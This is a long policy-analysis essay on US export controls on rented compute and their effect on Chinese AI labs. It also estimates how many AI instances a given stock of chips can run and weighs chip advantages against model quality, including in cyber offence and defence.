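BIS issued its rule on rented compute on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. At the speed DeepSeek reached, a cluster of that size would take five months to repeat V3's final training run and seven years to complete one as large as GPT-5's is estimated to have been.

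Lin (2026) reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that companies already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that BIS will judge each request separately. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

ChinaTalk modelled the rule's effect as a delay in compute. If Chinese companies reach a level of compute in June that they would have reached in March without the rule, the delay is three months. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, whether in China or abroad. Each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. If the effect stays proportional, stopping half of the rented compute would mean a delay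 of five or six months.

The model's largest unknown is how much the rule will stop, which explains about half of the spread in its results. That depends on what the rule covers, how many licences BIS approves and how much compute leaks through intermediaries. The rule exempts chips that only run "commercial recommender systems", which choose videos or products to show users. DayOne, which operates Johor's two largest sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A generous reading of the exemption could therefore let a large share of the rented chips through. The rule also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

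The delay also depends on how fast the remaining compute grows. A country that lost a third of its frontier compute once would fall only four months behind if the rest grew 3.4-fold a year. ChinaTalk's figure implies a delay of about ten months if the rule stops nearly all rented compute, so ChinaTalk must be assuming that China's remaining supply grows more slowly or that the share of rented chips rises. ChinaTalk expects the gap in model capability to be smaller than the gap in compute, since a follower can learn from the leader or steal its models.

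### Delays with more than one cause

Two flagship models are late or likely to be. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that defences against distillation contributed to the missed date, and that the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule was only days old when the first delay became public, so it can hardly be the main cause.

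Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents the compute it trains its models on and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to a source cited by The Business Times, the company expects the usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its compute abroad. The source thinks Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. Moonshot has also looked for compute to rent in Europe, which it would have less reason to do if it could replace chips with better methods.

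Unnamed people made these forecasts within days of the rule. If Chinese labs fall further behind in 2027, the cause will be hard to identify, because three things happened within a few months of each other: American labs tightened their defences against distillation, the United States restricted rented compute, and Anthropic released stronger models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the defences to take effect first, since distillation mainly helps labs refine existing models. He thinks the loss of rented chips will affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

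Comparing Chinese labs could help separate the causes. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips, while other developers combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware. If Moonshot and Alibaba slow down much more than DeepSeek, the loss of rented chips is a likely cause. If all of them fall behind together, distillation defences or faster American progress would be a better explanation. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic named both Moonshot and Alibaba in its accusations, so the new defences may also hurt them more.

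### What people at Chinese companies say

Chinese developers' confidence has changed quickly. Hindustan Times reported that early in 2026 they were pessimistic about outclassing American models before 2030. After GLM-5.2 came out in June, Elon Musk predicted that China would match the American frontier of the time by early 2027, and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long". By late November, Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, described the mood as "worried" in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

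Executives at larger companies have given investors more specific warnings. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and that updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's compute shortage could worsen over the next two years. These admissions are somewhat credible because they can hurt a company's share price, although Alibaba also makes its own AI chips and benefits if investors believe those chips are needed. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly stockpiled Nvidia chips. Smaller labs such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have fewer reserves and need to keep releasing new models to raise money.

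The most useful testimony comes from engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, because it covers the period before the new rule. They told reporters that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because of compute shortages. Chinese labs' lag behind the frontier narrowed during part of the same year. A shortage can therefore hold back a lab even while it is catching up, and these labs might have caught up faster with more chips.

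Jia Zijian, the founder of an education technology company, said the chip restrictions have had minimal effect on companies that build applications, because few of them train their own models and those that do don't need the most advanced chips.

### DeepSeek V5 and Chinese chips

DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, may soon provide a better test of whether Chinese labs can do without Nvidia. The company is training it on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to unnamed sources cited by Hindustan Times. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen models on chips designed by its own subsidiary. Until recently, Chinese labs mostly used domestic chips to run finished models and kept Nvidia's for the more demanding work of training.

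The hardware gap remains wide. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT will perform up to 2 quadrillion operations a second at low precision, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting very large numbers of chips. It has installed many of its newest chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centres, but the site has only about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre.

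Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western levels of performance. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term and China's dependence on foreign chips to fall over time. Nvidia's H200, which the United States now allows to be sold to China, could serve Chinese companies as a stopgap. China has in effect blocked imports of the chip, but a large number are reportedly in Hong Kong and the Chinese government could let some in.

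If V5 comes close to the American frontier, it will show that DeepSeek has found another source of usable compute rather than that it needs less compute. A poor or late V5 could mean that DeepSeek had too few Ascend chips, or that its engineers needed longer to get unfamiliar hardware and software working. To tell these two explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how many chips DeepSeek used and for how long, which they already know for V3.

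## How many AI instances a stock of chips can run

The chips that train a model can also run it, and one instance needs only a tiny fraction of them. A lab that has just finished a large training run can therefore run many instances at once. Estimates of how many range from thousands to billions, mostly because of different assumptions about a few inputs.

### The basic count

The number of instances is the number of tokens the chips can write each second, divided by the number each instance writes:

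**instances = chips × tokens per second per chip / tokens per second per instance**

An example from 2024, now of historical interest, shows how the formula works. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on clusters of about 24,000 H100s. One H100 running the 70-billion-parameter version could write about 2,000 tokens a second in total. If each instance writes 40 tokens a second, one chip can run 50 instances, and the cluster can run 1.2 million:

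**24,000 × 2,000 / 40 = 1,200,000**

The speed of 40 tokens a second is a choice. The same cluster could run 4.8 million instances at 10 tokens a second, a generous estimate of how fast people think in words, or 160,000 instances at 300 tokens a second. The total output is 48 million tokens a second in every case, so the number of instances means little without their speed.

### Why training clusters can run so many copies

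Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third as many as training on a token. DeepSeek-V3's training run used 2,048 chips to process 14.8 trillion tokens in about 54 days, or 3.2 million tokens a second. At the same rate of operations, those chips could generate about 9.5 million tokens a second with the finished model, enough for about 240,000 instances at 40 tokens a second each. The real number would be lower, because chips perform fewer operations per second when generating text than when training.

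The model's size cancels out of this calculation because a larger model needs proportionally more operations both to train and to run. The count rises when a model is trained on more text in the same time, and labs usually train larger models on more text. Tom Davidson estimated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it at 10 tokens a second. A successor with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would take 100 times the compute to train but ten times as much to run. A cluster large enough to train it in the same time could therefore run about 3 million copies.

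Amodei similarly expected a lab's training chips to run "millions" of copies of a powerful model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, calls the number of copies a key parameter because it determines how much a new model can affect the world on the day it is ready.

### Memory and long contexts

To write each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with stored information about the text so far. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out what this means for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open model from Moonshot, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips.

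At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading them all takes about 0.9 milliseconds. A single reading serves every user on the rack, so serving many users together is much more efficient. But each user has a separate store of past text, about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, total output rises until the rack has about 870 users. After that the processors are fully busy, and each additional user slows the others. With 25,000 tokens of text per user, the rack reaches that point at 130 users.

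Epoch AI adjusted these figures to match 111 test runs on real hardware. It then estimated the total output of the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which make up roughly 40% of the world's AI processing power. Dividing that output by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thinks users would accept, gives the number of instances.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all chips | Tokens per second per chip | Instances at 35 tokens a second |
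|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 5,900 | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 1,800 | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 150 | 14 million |

The same chips run 40 times as many instances in the first row as in the last. A modern chip runs about 170 instances with short texts, compared with 50 for the H100 in the 2024 example, but only about four with long texts.

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, read far more than they write. In coding tests with Moonshot's Kimi K3, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that only 2.5% to 3.6% of tokens were output, while 90% to 94% were cached input, which is text the system had already processed and stored for reuse. Caching saves computation, but the stored text still takes up memory. Output still made up at least half of the cost, so a company's total token count is a poor guide to how much work its chips are doing.

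Larger models reduce the count too. When processing power is the limit, a model with ten times as many active parameters produces about a tenth as much output per chip. Memory could become the tighter limit if an AGI had to keep a lot of information at hand. A GB200 rack holds 13.4 terabytes, so if each instance needed one terabyte of its own, a million instances would take about 75,000 racks, or 5.4 million chips, even if they generated text very slowly.

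Memory is also in short supply. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports forecasts that the shortage could last through at least 2027, because new factories cost $15 billion to $20 billion and take several years to start production.

### Reasoning at run time

Reasoning models generate many more tokens per task than models that answer straight away, so the same chips complete fewer tasks. The cluster in the 2024 example generates 48 million tokens a second, which is enough to finish 24,000 tasks a second at 2,000 tokens per task, or 240 at 200,000 tokens per task.

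The cluster can still run 1.2 million instances, but each now takes 83 minutes to do a task that used to take 50 seconds. If the system makes 100 attempts in parallel and picks the best, the cluster can work on only 12,000 tasks at once, though at the old speed. Ord treats fewer copies and slower copies as roughly equivalent because they do the same amount of work in a day. The loss could exceed a factor of 100, since a long chain of reasoning also adds to the text the chips must keep in memory.

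Run-time reasoning weakens the prediction of millions of copies because it lets a lab reach a capability without building the huge cluster that would have run them. An earlier version of Ord's report, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two routes, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

**effective increase = increase in training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute**

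Suppose a lab wants the capability that 100 times as much training compute would give it. If it trains a larger model on a cluster 100 times as big, Davidson's assumptions imply that it can run ten times as many copies as before. If it instead keeps its old model and chips and relies on reasoning alone, it needs about 720 times as much inference for each task, so it can do only about 1/720 of the work. The AI is equally capable either way, but the lab can do about 7,200 times as much with the larger cluster. Because that cluster has 100 times as many chips, the difference per chip is about 72-fold.

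The rule is rough because extra reasoning helps most with mathematics and programming, where a system can check its answers, and the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. A lab can spend 1,000 times as much on a hard proof as on a simple question, so the average cost depends on the mix of work. Ord thinks running the first human-level systems might cost more than employing the people they could replace.

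Evidence from recent models makes a penalty that large less likely. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the AI safety group Redwood Research argues that most of the recent increase in compute per task comes from models taking on bigger tasks rather than thinking longer about the same ones. If a job that takes a person ten times as long also takes ten times the tokens, an instance does as much human-equivalent work per token on the longer job as on the shorter one.

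The cost figures support this. Redwood Research estimates that when frontier models attempt tasks at the limit of their ability, where they succeed half the time, each attempt costs about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. Each success would therefore cost about 6%, provided that checking which attempts worked costs little. Ord's concern could still apply to the first AGI if developers reach it by using much more run-time reasoning than they do now.

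### Five ways to count future AGIs

For models that don't exist yet, the largest uncertainty is how much compute each instance will need. A hypothetical 100-day training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would require chips that perform about 2.3 × 10²² useful operations a second. The table shows how many instances those chips could run under different assumptions. Estimates based on token counts assume each instance runs at 10 tokens a second.

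| Assumption about running costs | Instances |
|---|---|
| Cost per token grows as fast as training compute, starting from GPT-3 | 10,000 |
| Each instance uses 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain | 23 million |
| The model has 100 times GPT-4's parameters and runs on 102 million H100-equivalents | 26 million |
| Parameters and training data grow equally, starting from Davidson's figure for GPT-4 | 30 million |
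| Cost per token stays at GPT-4's level | 8.6 billion |

The first assumption is the least plausible, because it means a larger cluster never runs more copies. The last requires labs to make models vastly more capable without using more compute per token. It also relies on a rough estimate that OpenAI's service was generating about 9 million tokens a second in 2024.

The three middle results agree closely, but two of them assume the same 100-fold growth in model size, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The brain estimate is more independent but uncertain. With the 10¹⁴ operations that Byrnes considers a conservative upper bound, the result would be 230 million instances.

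The four counts based on tokens assume that a model gets as much done with each token as a person does. If it needed 1,000 tokens where a person needs one, 26 million instances would do the work of 26,000 people. If human speed were instead set at 100 tokens a minute, one estimate of the pace of a person's inner monologue, those four counts would be six times as high, while the brain-based count would stay the same. Given these uncertainties, any figure from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of human equivalents is defensible.

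Near-term forecasts rely less on extrapolation. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate that all the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models.

Dean forecast that by the end of 2027 the leading lab could use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people, but Dean assumed large efficiency gains and mostly specialised inference chips.

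### How many instances run today

The largest count a lab has reported is much smaller. Anthropic's busiest internal platform ran about 30,000 agents at a time in 2026. Running that many instances of Kimi K2.6 would take only about 7,000 chips at Epoch AI's rate for very long texts, which is about four instances per chip. Anthropic's models may well need more, but even ten times as many chips would use a small part of the roughly 2 gigawatts the company had at the start of the year. The number of agents probably reflects how much useful work Anthropic has for them and what else it wants to do with its chips.

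Meta's use is on a similar scale. Its 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. That averages about 12 tokens per second per employee over 24 hours, or a third of an instance. Across the company, this is equivalent to 25,000 to 30,000 instances running around the clock.

Google is probably the largest producer of tokens. If its models process eight input tokens for each output token, as Epoch AI assumes, they generate about 130 million tokens a second, equal to the output of 3.7 million instances. But much of that output is short summaries of search results, which isn't comparable to the work of an employee.

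In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) converted tokens into human labour. They estimated that OpenAI had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on the narrow set of tasks that AI could already do. The number of instances is therefore a ceiling on the work available, and how close a lab gets to it depends on what the model can do.

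### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

As a fixed level of capability gets cheaper, the same budget buys more instances. Estimates of how fast the price falls depend heavily on what they measure.

| Source | What it prices | Fall in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index, in PYMNTS | Tokens at GPT-3.5's level, 2022 to 2024 | about 19-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens at equal performance, 2023 to 2025 | at least 3-fold |
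| *The Price of Progress* | A given benchmark score | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | A given benchmark score | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Intelligence* | A completed task | no clear direction |

The price per token is the easiest measure to track. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 in just under two years. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found a drop of more than tenfold over a similar period, with large differences between tasks. Neither figure accounts for the extra tokens a newer model may write to get the same answer.

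*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year overall. It fell almost 32-fold for the strongest models and only 1.7-fold for the weakest. The paper also found that much of the apparent progress on some benchmarks came from using more expensive models.

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen 13-fold each year since 2023, based on the cheapest model able to reach each score. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* ("Neither electricity nor batteries") gives an example from a test of doctoral-level science questions. An OpenAI reasoning model from the first half of 2025 reached a certain score at $0.30 per question, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched it less than 18 months later for $0.0004. Most customers save less than this, since few switch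 to the cheapest model every time a new one comes out. Developers may also have trained newer models with the tests in mind.

According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of reaching a given score falls 66% a quarter when a capability is new and 32% a quarter after two years, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. One possible reason is that the first company to offer a capability can charge extra until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early drop is lost profit, which doesn't increase the number of instances the same chips can run.

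The price of a completed task would be the best guide to how much work a stock of chips can do, but nobody has measured its trend well. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) multiplies each model's price by the number of tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. Its central estimate, adjusted for quality, is that the price has risen since April 2025, but the uncertainty ranges from a steep fall to more than a doubling each year. About two-thirds of the observations rely on token counts measured later. Studies of falling prices track a frontier of the cheapest models, and the data include only 14 of the 87 models on it, so the paper can't refute those studies.

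These trends are central to a disagreement between Ord and Epoch AI. Ord stresses that developers pay for training once but pay for inference every time they use a model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts this but argues that the burden may not last, because the cost of a given capability falls so quickly. If it falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, a system that starts out 100 times too expensive becomes affordable in two to three years. Epoch AI's reply is convincing about the long run, but Ord's point matters more when AGI arrives, because a two-year wait for affordable copies would be a long time in a race where the lead is measured in months.

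### What a tenfold chip advantage is worth

If two states run the same model with the same methods, the one with ten times the chips can run ten times as many instances. The other can make up the difference only with efficiency gains that its rival doesn't have. By the lag formula given earlier, it needs log *R* / log *g* years of such gains, where *R* is the chip advantage and *g* is the factor by which efficiency alone improves each year. A tenfold advantage takes 1.4 years to offset when *g* is 5 and one year when *g* is 10. The sevenfold advantage that Epoch AI estimates the United States has over China takes 1.2 and 0.8 years. The state with fewer chips would have to stay that far ahead in methods and keep them secret, since its rival's methods improve too.

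Falling prices overstate how much methods improve, because prices also fall when chips get better. Epoch AI estimates that the processing power a dollar buys has risen about 49% a year. Removing that from a 5-fold to 10-fold annual price drop leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 a year. At that rate, a tenfold chip advantage equals 1.2 to 1.9 years of improvement in methods. If falling profit margins caused part of the price drop, the advantage would equal more years. These estimates apply only to running a model, because a method that halves the cost of inference may not make training more efficient.

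A chip advantage can also grow. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size to rise 3.4-fold a year as companies install more and better chips. If two states started with equal capacity, and one's stayed the same while the other's grew at that rate, the gap would reach tenfold in just under two years.

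## Whether running more instances matters more than training the best model

Lennart Heim thinks being able to run more instances matters more than having the best model. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year and warned American policymakers not to overreact. In 2026, CAISI still measured Chinese models as several months behind, but his argument doesn't depend on exact parity.

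### Heim's case for numbers

In Heim's factory analogy, described earlier, a shortage of chips limits a country's ability to deploy AI widely more than its ability to train a good model. He also treats AI systems as "virtual employees" that do the work of remote colleagues. He argues that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, can put proportionally more of them to work in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research. That figure overstates the gap in the commentary's own chart, which gives the United States 77% of compute and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to 1.

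A government can fix a shortage of chips for training more easily than a shortage for deployment. Training one frontier model takes a small part of a country's chips, so the government can divert them from other uses. A country that wants AI in every hospital, factory and ministry can't make up a shortage this way, because it would be taking chips from the places it wants to supply.

The compute shortage may also make itself worse. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview with Heim and Chris Miller from around the end of 2024, Heim describes a lab that can serve 1 million users instead of 10 million. It collects less data and earns less revenue, so it can buy fewer chips for its next model.

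Miller doubted that China was short of chips. Renting AI chips reportedly cost less there than in the United States, and most big Chinese technology companies weren't raising their spending on AI infrastructure as steadily as Google or Microsoft. If demand was weak, more chips would not have meant more AI employees. The evidence has since moved in Heim's favour, as Alibaba has warned investors about its compute shortage and DeepSeek has restricted its chatbot. But Miller's point still means the claim holds only if there is more useful work than instances to do it.

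The number of instances a chip can run also depends on the model's design. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had developed a design that processes text with less compute and memory, and that Moonshot had built another that handles up to a million tokens at a time. These designs let Chinese labs run more instances on their existing chips. But Zhipu has already adopted DeepSeek's design, and American labs can too.

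### A copied model still needs chips

A state that steals or downloads a finished model skips training but still needs chips to run many copies of it. Theft can therefore erase a leader's advantage in model quality, even though the leader can still run more copies.

Ord considers a future in which training compute stops growing and models need 100 times as much inference compute for each task. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and running it widely costs another $1 billion a year. Someone who steals the model avoids the training cost, which is half of the first year's total. If the running cost rises to $100 billion, the theft saves only about 1%. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* applies the same reasoning to states and concludes that the one with the most chips and power for inference may outcompete another that steals a frontier model.

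This protection works only against a thief who wants to use the model widely. Ord notes that someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons may need high performance on just a few tasks. Run-time reasoning could make that threat worse, because using more compute on each task would bring weaker models up to the required level.

### Why training and running a model reinforce each other

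Developers pay to train a model once, and every copy benefits. Epoch AI calls this "train once, deploy many" and argues that it lets output grow faster than compute.

The model starts from two assumptions. Running twice as many copies doubles output. A developer can also divide training compute by any factor *x* and keep output constant by multiplying inference compute by *x^c*. Dividing training compute *T* all the way down to 1 therefore means multiplying inference compute *I* by *T^c*. Since output is proportional to inference compute, it follows that:

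**output = constant × I × T^c**

The exponent *c* is how many orders of magnitude of inference compute a developer saves by adding one order of magnitude of training compute. Epoch AI estimates *c* at around 1, with substantial uncertainty, and uses that value in a worked example comparing four models.

| Model | Training operations | Inference operations | Total | Relative output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
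| A | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| B | 1 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| C | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| D | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 |

Model D uses twice as much compute as model A and produces four times as much output. By the same formula, a state with seven times its rival's chips, divided in the same way, would produce 49 times as much. If the rival copied the better model, the ratio would fall to seven. Without copying, the real gap is probably well below 49, because distillation and efficient methods have kept Chinese models closer than one would expect from their training compute alone.

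Training and inference compute are complements here, meaning that more of one raises the value of adding to the other. Doubling inference compute adds one unit of output with model A's training and two with model C's, so simply ranking one above the other makes little sense. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a preliminary model of national power, splits a country's compute between training and inference. In Epoch AI's formula with *c* at 1, output is highest when training gets half, but any share from 30% to 70% yields at least 84% of the maximum. A country that put only 5% into training would get 19% of the maximum and would gain far more from better training than from running more copies.

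Better training seems to increase what a model can do with extra inference compute. UK AISI tested several models on a simulated attack on a company's network, giving each the same budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The models kept making progress as the budget grew, and UK AISI thinks they would probably improve further with larger budgets, especially the recent ones.

The formula has limits. Developers can usually trade training against inference compute over only a few orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI accepts that extra training eventually stops helping with any given task. The formula also leaves out prices and research compute. Four times as much legal advice won't be worth four times as much if the price of advice falls, and research takes about half of a leading lab's chips. Critics of the instance argument most dispute the formula's assumption that twice as many copies produce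 twice the output.

### When one better model beats many copies

Epoch AI's formula can convert a lead in models into an equivalent number of chips. At the growth rates used earlier, 3.4-fold to 13.6-fold a year, a seven-month lead equals 2 to 4.6 times as much effective training compute. If *c* is 1, the lead is worth the same multiple of inference chips, which is less than the American advantage of about seven to one. But Ord cites estimates that ten times the inference compute per task is worth only three to ten times the training compute, which puts *c* between 1 and 2.1. If *c* is 2.1, the same lead is worth 4.5 to 25 times as many chips, so the formula doesn't determine which advantage is larger.

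Averages also don't show how models perform at the edge of their ability. Anthropic tested whether its models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. If both models made a similar number of attempts, a state with the older model would have needed about 90 times as many attempts to match that total.

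More attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and someone can recognise success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then:

**chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

UK AISI's simulated cyberattack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts, and no other model finished it. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports that by July the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven of ten attempts, and Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 had finished it in one of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure these rates well, but if they are accurate, Kimi would need 11 or 12 attempts to match the best model's 70% chance of success in a single attempt. A weaker model would then need more inference compute for the same result, which a country short of chips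 would struggle to provide.

Reliability matters most when one mistake ruins the job. In a 32-step job, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes without error 19% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time does so 72% of the time. Economists call such work O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that office work is like this, so the best people account for a disproportionate share of its value. A million copies of a mediocre employee might then add little, but copies of a model as good as the best people could have an explosive effect.

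Extra copies of a weaker model can make up some of the difference in quality by checking each other's work, at least where mistakes are easy to spot. A lead in models is also shorter-lived than a lead in chips. A developer seven months behind will match today's best model in seven months, but may still have far fewer chips.

### Speed and number of copies

Some work resists division because each step needs the result of the one before. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much extra workers can help:

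**speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)**

If 10% of the work has to happen in sequence, ten copies finish 5.3 times as fast as one, and 100 copies finish 9.2 times as fast. Adding more copies can never make the work more than ten times as fast. A single instance that thinks ten times as fast speeds up all of the work tenfold, including the sequential part.

This matters for AGI because AI systems may think much faster than people. Ord cites Amodei's estimate that they run at 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that systems relying on long run-time reasoning could be slower than people. At 50 times human speed, one instance could do 50 years of sequential mathematics in a year, whereas 50 instances at human speed could each do only one year's worth. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, described earlier, making researchers 30 times faster also had more than twice the effect of having 30 times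 as many.

Speed has diminishing returns too. Chess programs gain less strength from each extra second of search, and a fast AI scientist still has to wait for cells to grow or a training run to finish. Speed is therefore most valuable in mathematics, software design and planning, where little of the work involves waiting for outside events.

Having more chips doesn't automatically make each instance faster. In Epoch AI's idealised example of a rack running Kimi K2.6, described earlier, the chips need about 0.9 milliseconds to read the model from memory and write one token for each user. That limits each user to about 1,100 tokens a second, however many such racks a state owns. Engineers can raise the limit by spreading the model over more chips or having it predict several tokens at once, but faster memory raises it directly. A state with older chips may therefore have slower instances as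 well as fewer of them.

### What happens when copies work together

Copies of a model that share a task have to exchange information. If each one communicates with all the others, ten copies form 45 pairs and 100 copies form 4,950. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that token use grew with the square of the number of agents, while performance typically rose and then fell, with the best number depending on the task. On logic problems, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B dropped by about 27% as the number of agents rose from one to eight, because redundant or inconsistent reasoning from some agents misled others.

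*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, giving both the same total compute. A team with a coordinator scored 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, a task that divides easily into parts. On planning tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Mistakes spread easily when the agents' work went unchecked, and a coordinator reduced this by about three-quarters.

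A state with ten times the chips doesn't have to split one agent's budget among ten, as Kim and colleagues did, so their results understate what extra compute can do. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tests something closer to a growing workforce. When the number of agents running OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 10 to 20, they completed 187 tasks instead of 103. If every doubling raised output by the same 82%, ten times the agents would do 7.3 times the work. But the agents also sent more messages per task, and some models coordinated much worse in the larger group.

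Better organisation can reduce the loss. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) borrows from a classic book on software projects, known for its warning that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The paper arranges agents like a surgical team and limits which agents can communicate with each other, which keeps more of the benefit of working in parallel.

Many jobs don't require instances to communicate with each other. An instance that helps one customer doesn't need access to another customer's conversation. For such work, output grows in proportion to the number of instances until the valuable jobs run out.

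The data that instances collect also has diminishing returns, which weakens Heim's feedback loop. Dwarkesh Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a lot from their work and the next thousand to learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. He also observes that earlier advantages of this kind, such as data from chatbot users, have done little to reduce competition between AI companies.

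### Uses that need few instances

A state may not need a large AI workforce to do serious damage. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reports that 1,000 runs of Mythos Preview against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a flaw from 1998 that lets an attacker crash machines over the internet. Any state with a capable enough model could afford the ten attempts at UK AISI's simulated attack, which cost about $125,000, roughly the price of six H100s.

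In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) argues that defenders have to use more tokens finding flaws than attackers use exploiting them. An attacker can concentrate on one target, but a government has to protect many. If it had to match a $125,000 attack on each of 10,000 important systems, it would need to spend $1.25 billion. A country with more chips could protect more systems, but an attacker could still succeed by targeting one it had missed.

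Defenders don't have to repeat all of this work, since one repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic says Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Breunig's rule also assumes that extra tokens keep finding new flaws. UK AISI saw no plateau in its simulated attack up to 100 million tokens, but a given model might eventually find no more flaws in carefully repaired software.

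Nobody has yet shown that a handful of instances can win a conflict. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about what a state could do if it removed a model's safeguards and saved its discoveries for a war.

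### How fast organisations can absorb AI workers

Chips may matter less than the ability to find work for the AI instances they run. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws on his study of more than ten general-purpose technologies (those that, like electricity, change many industries), which he found took decades to spread. Electricity changed armed forces gradually, mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and much less through dramatic new weapons.

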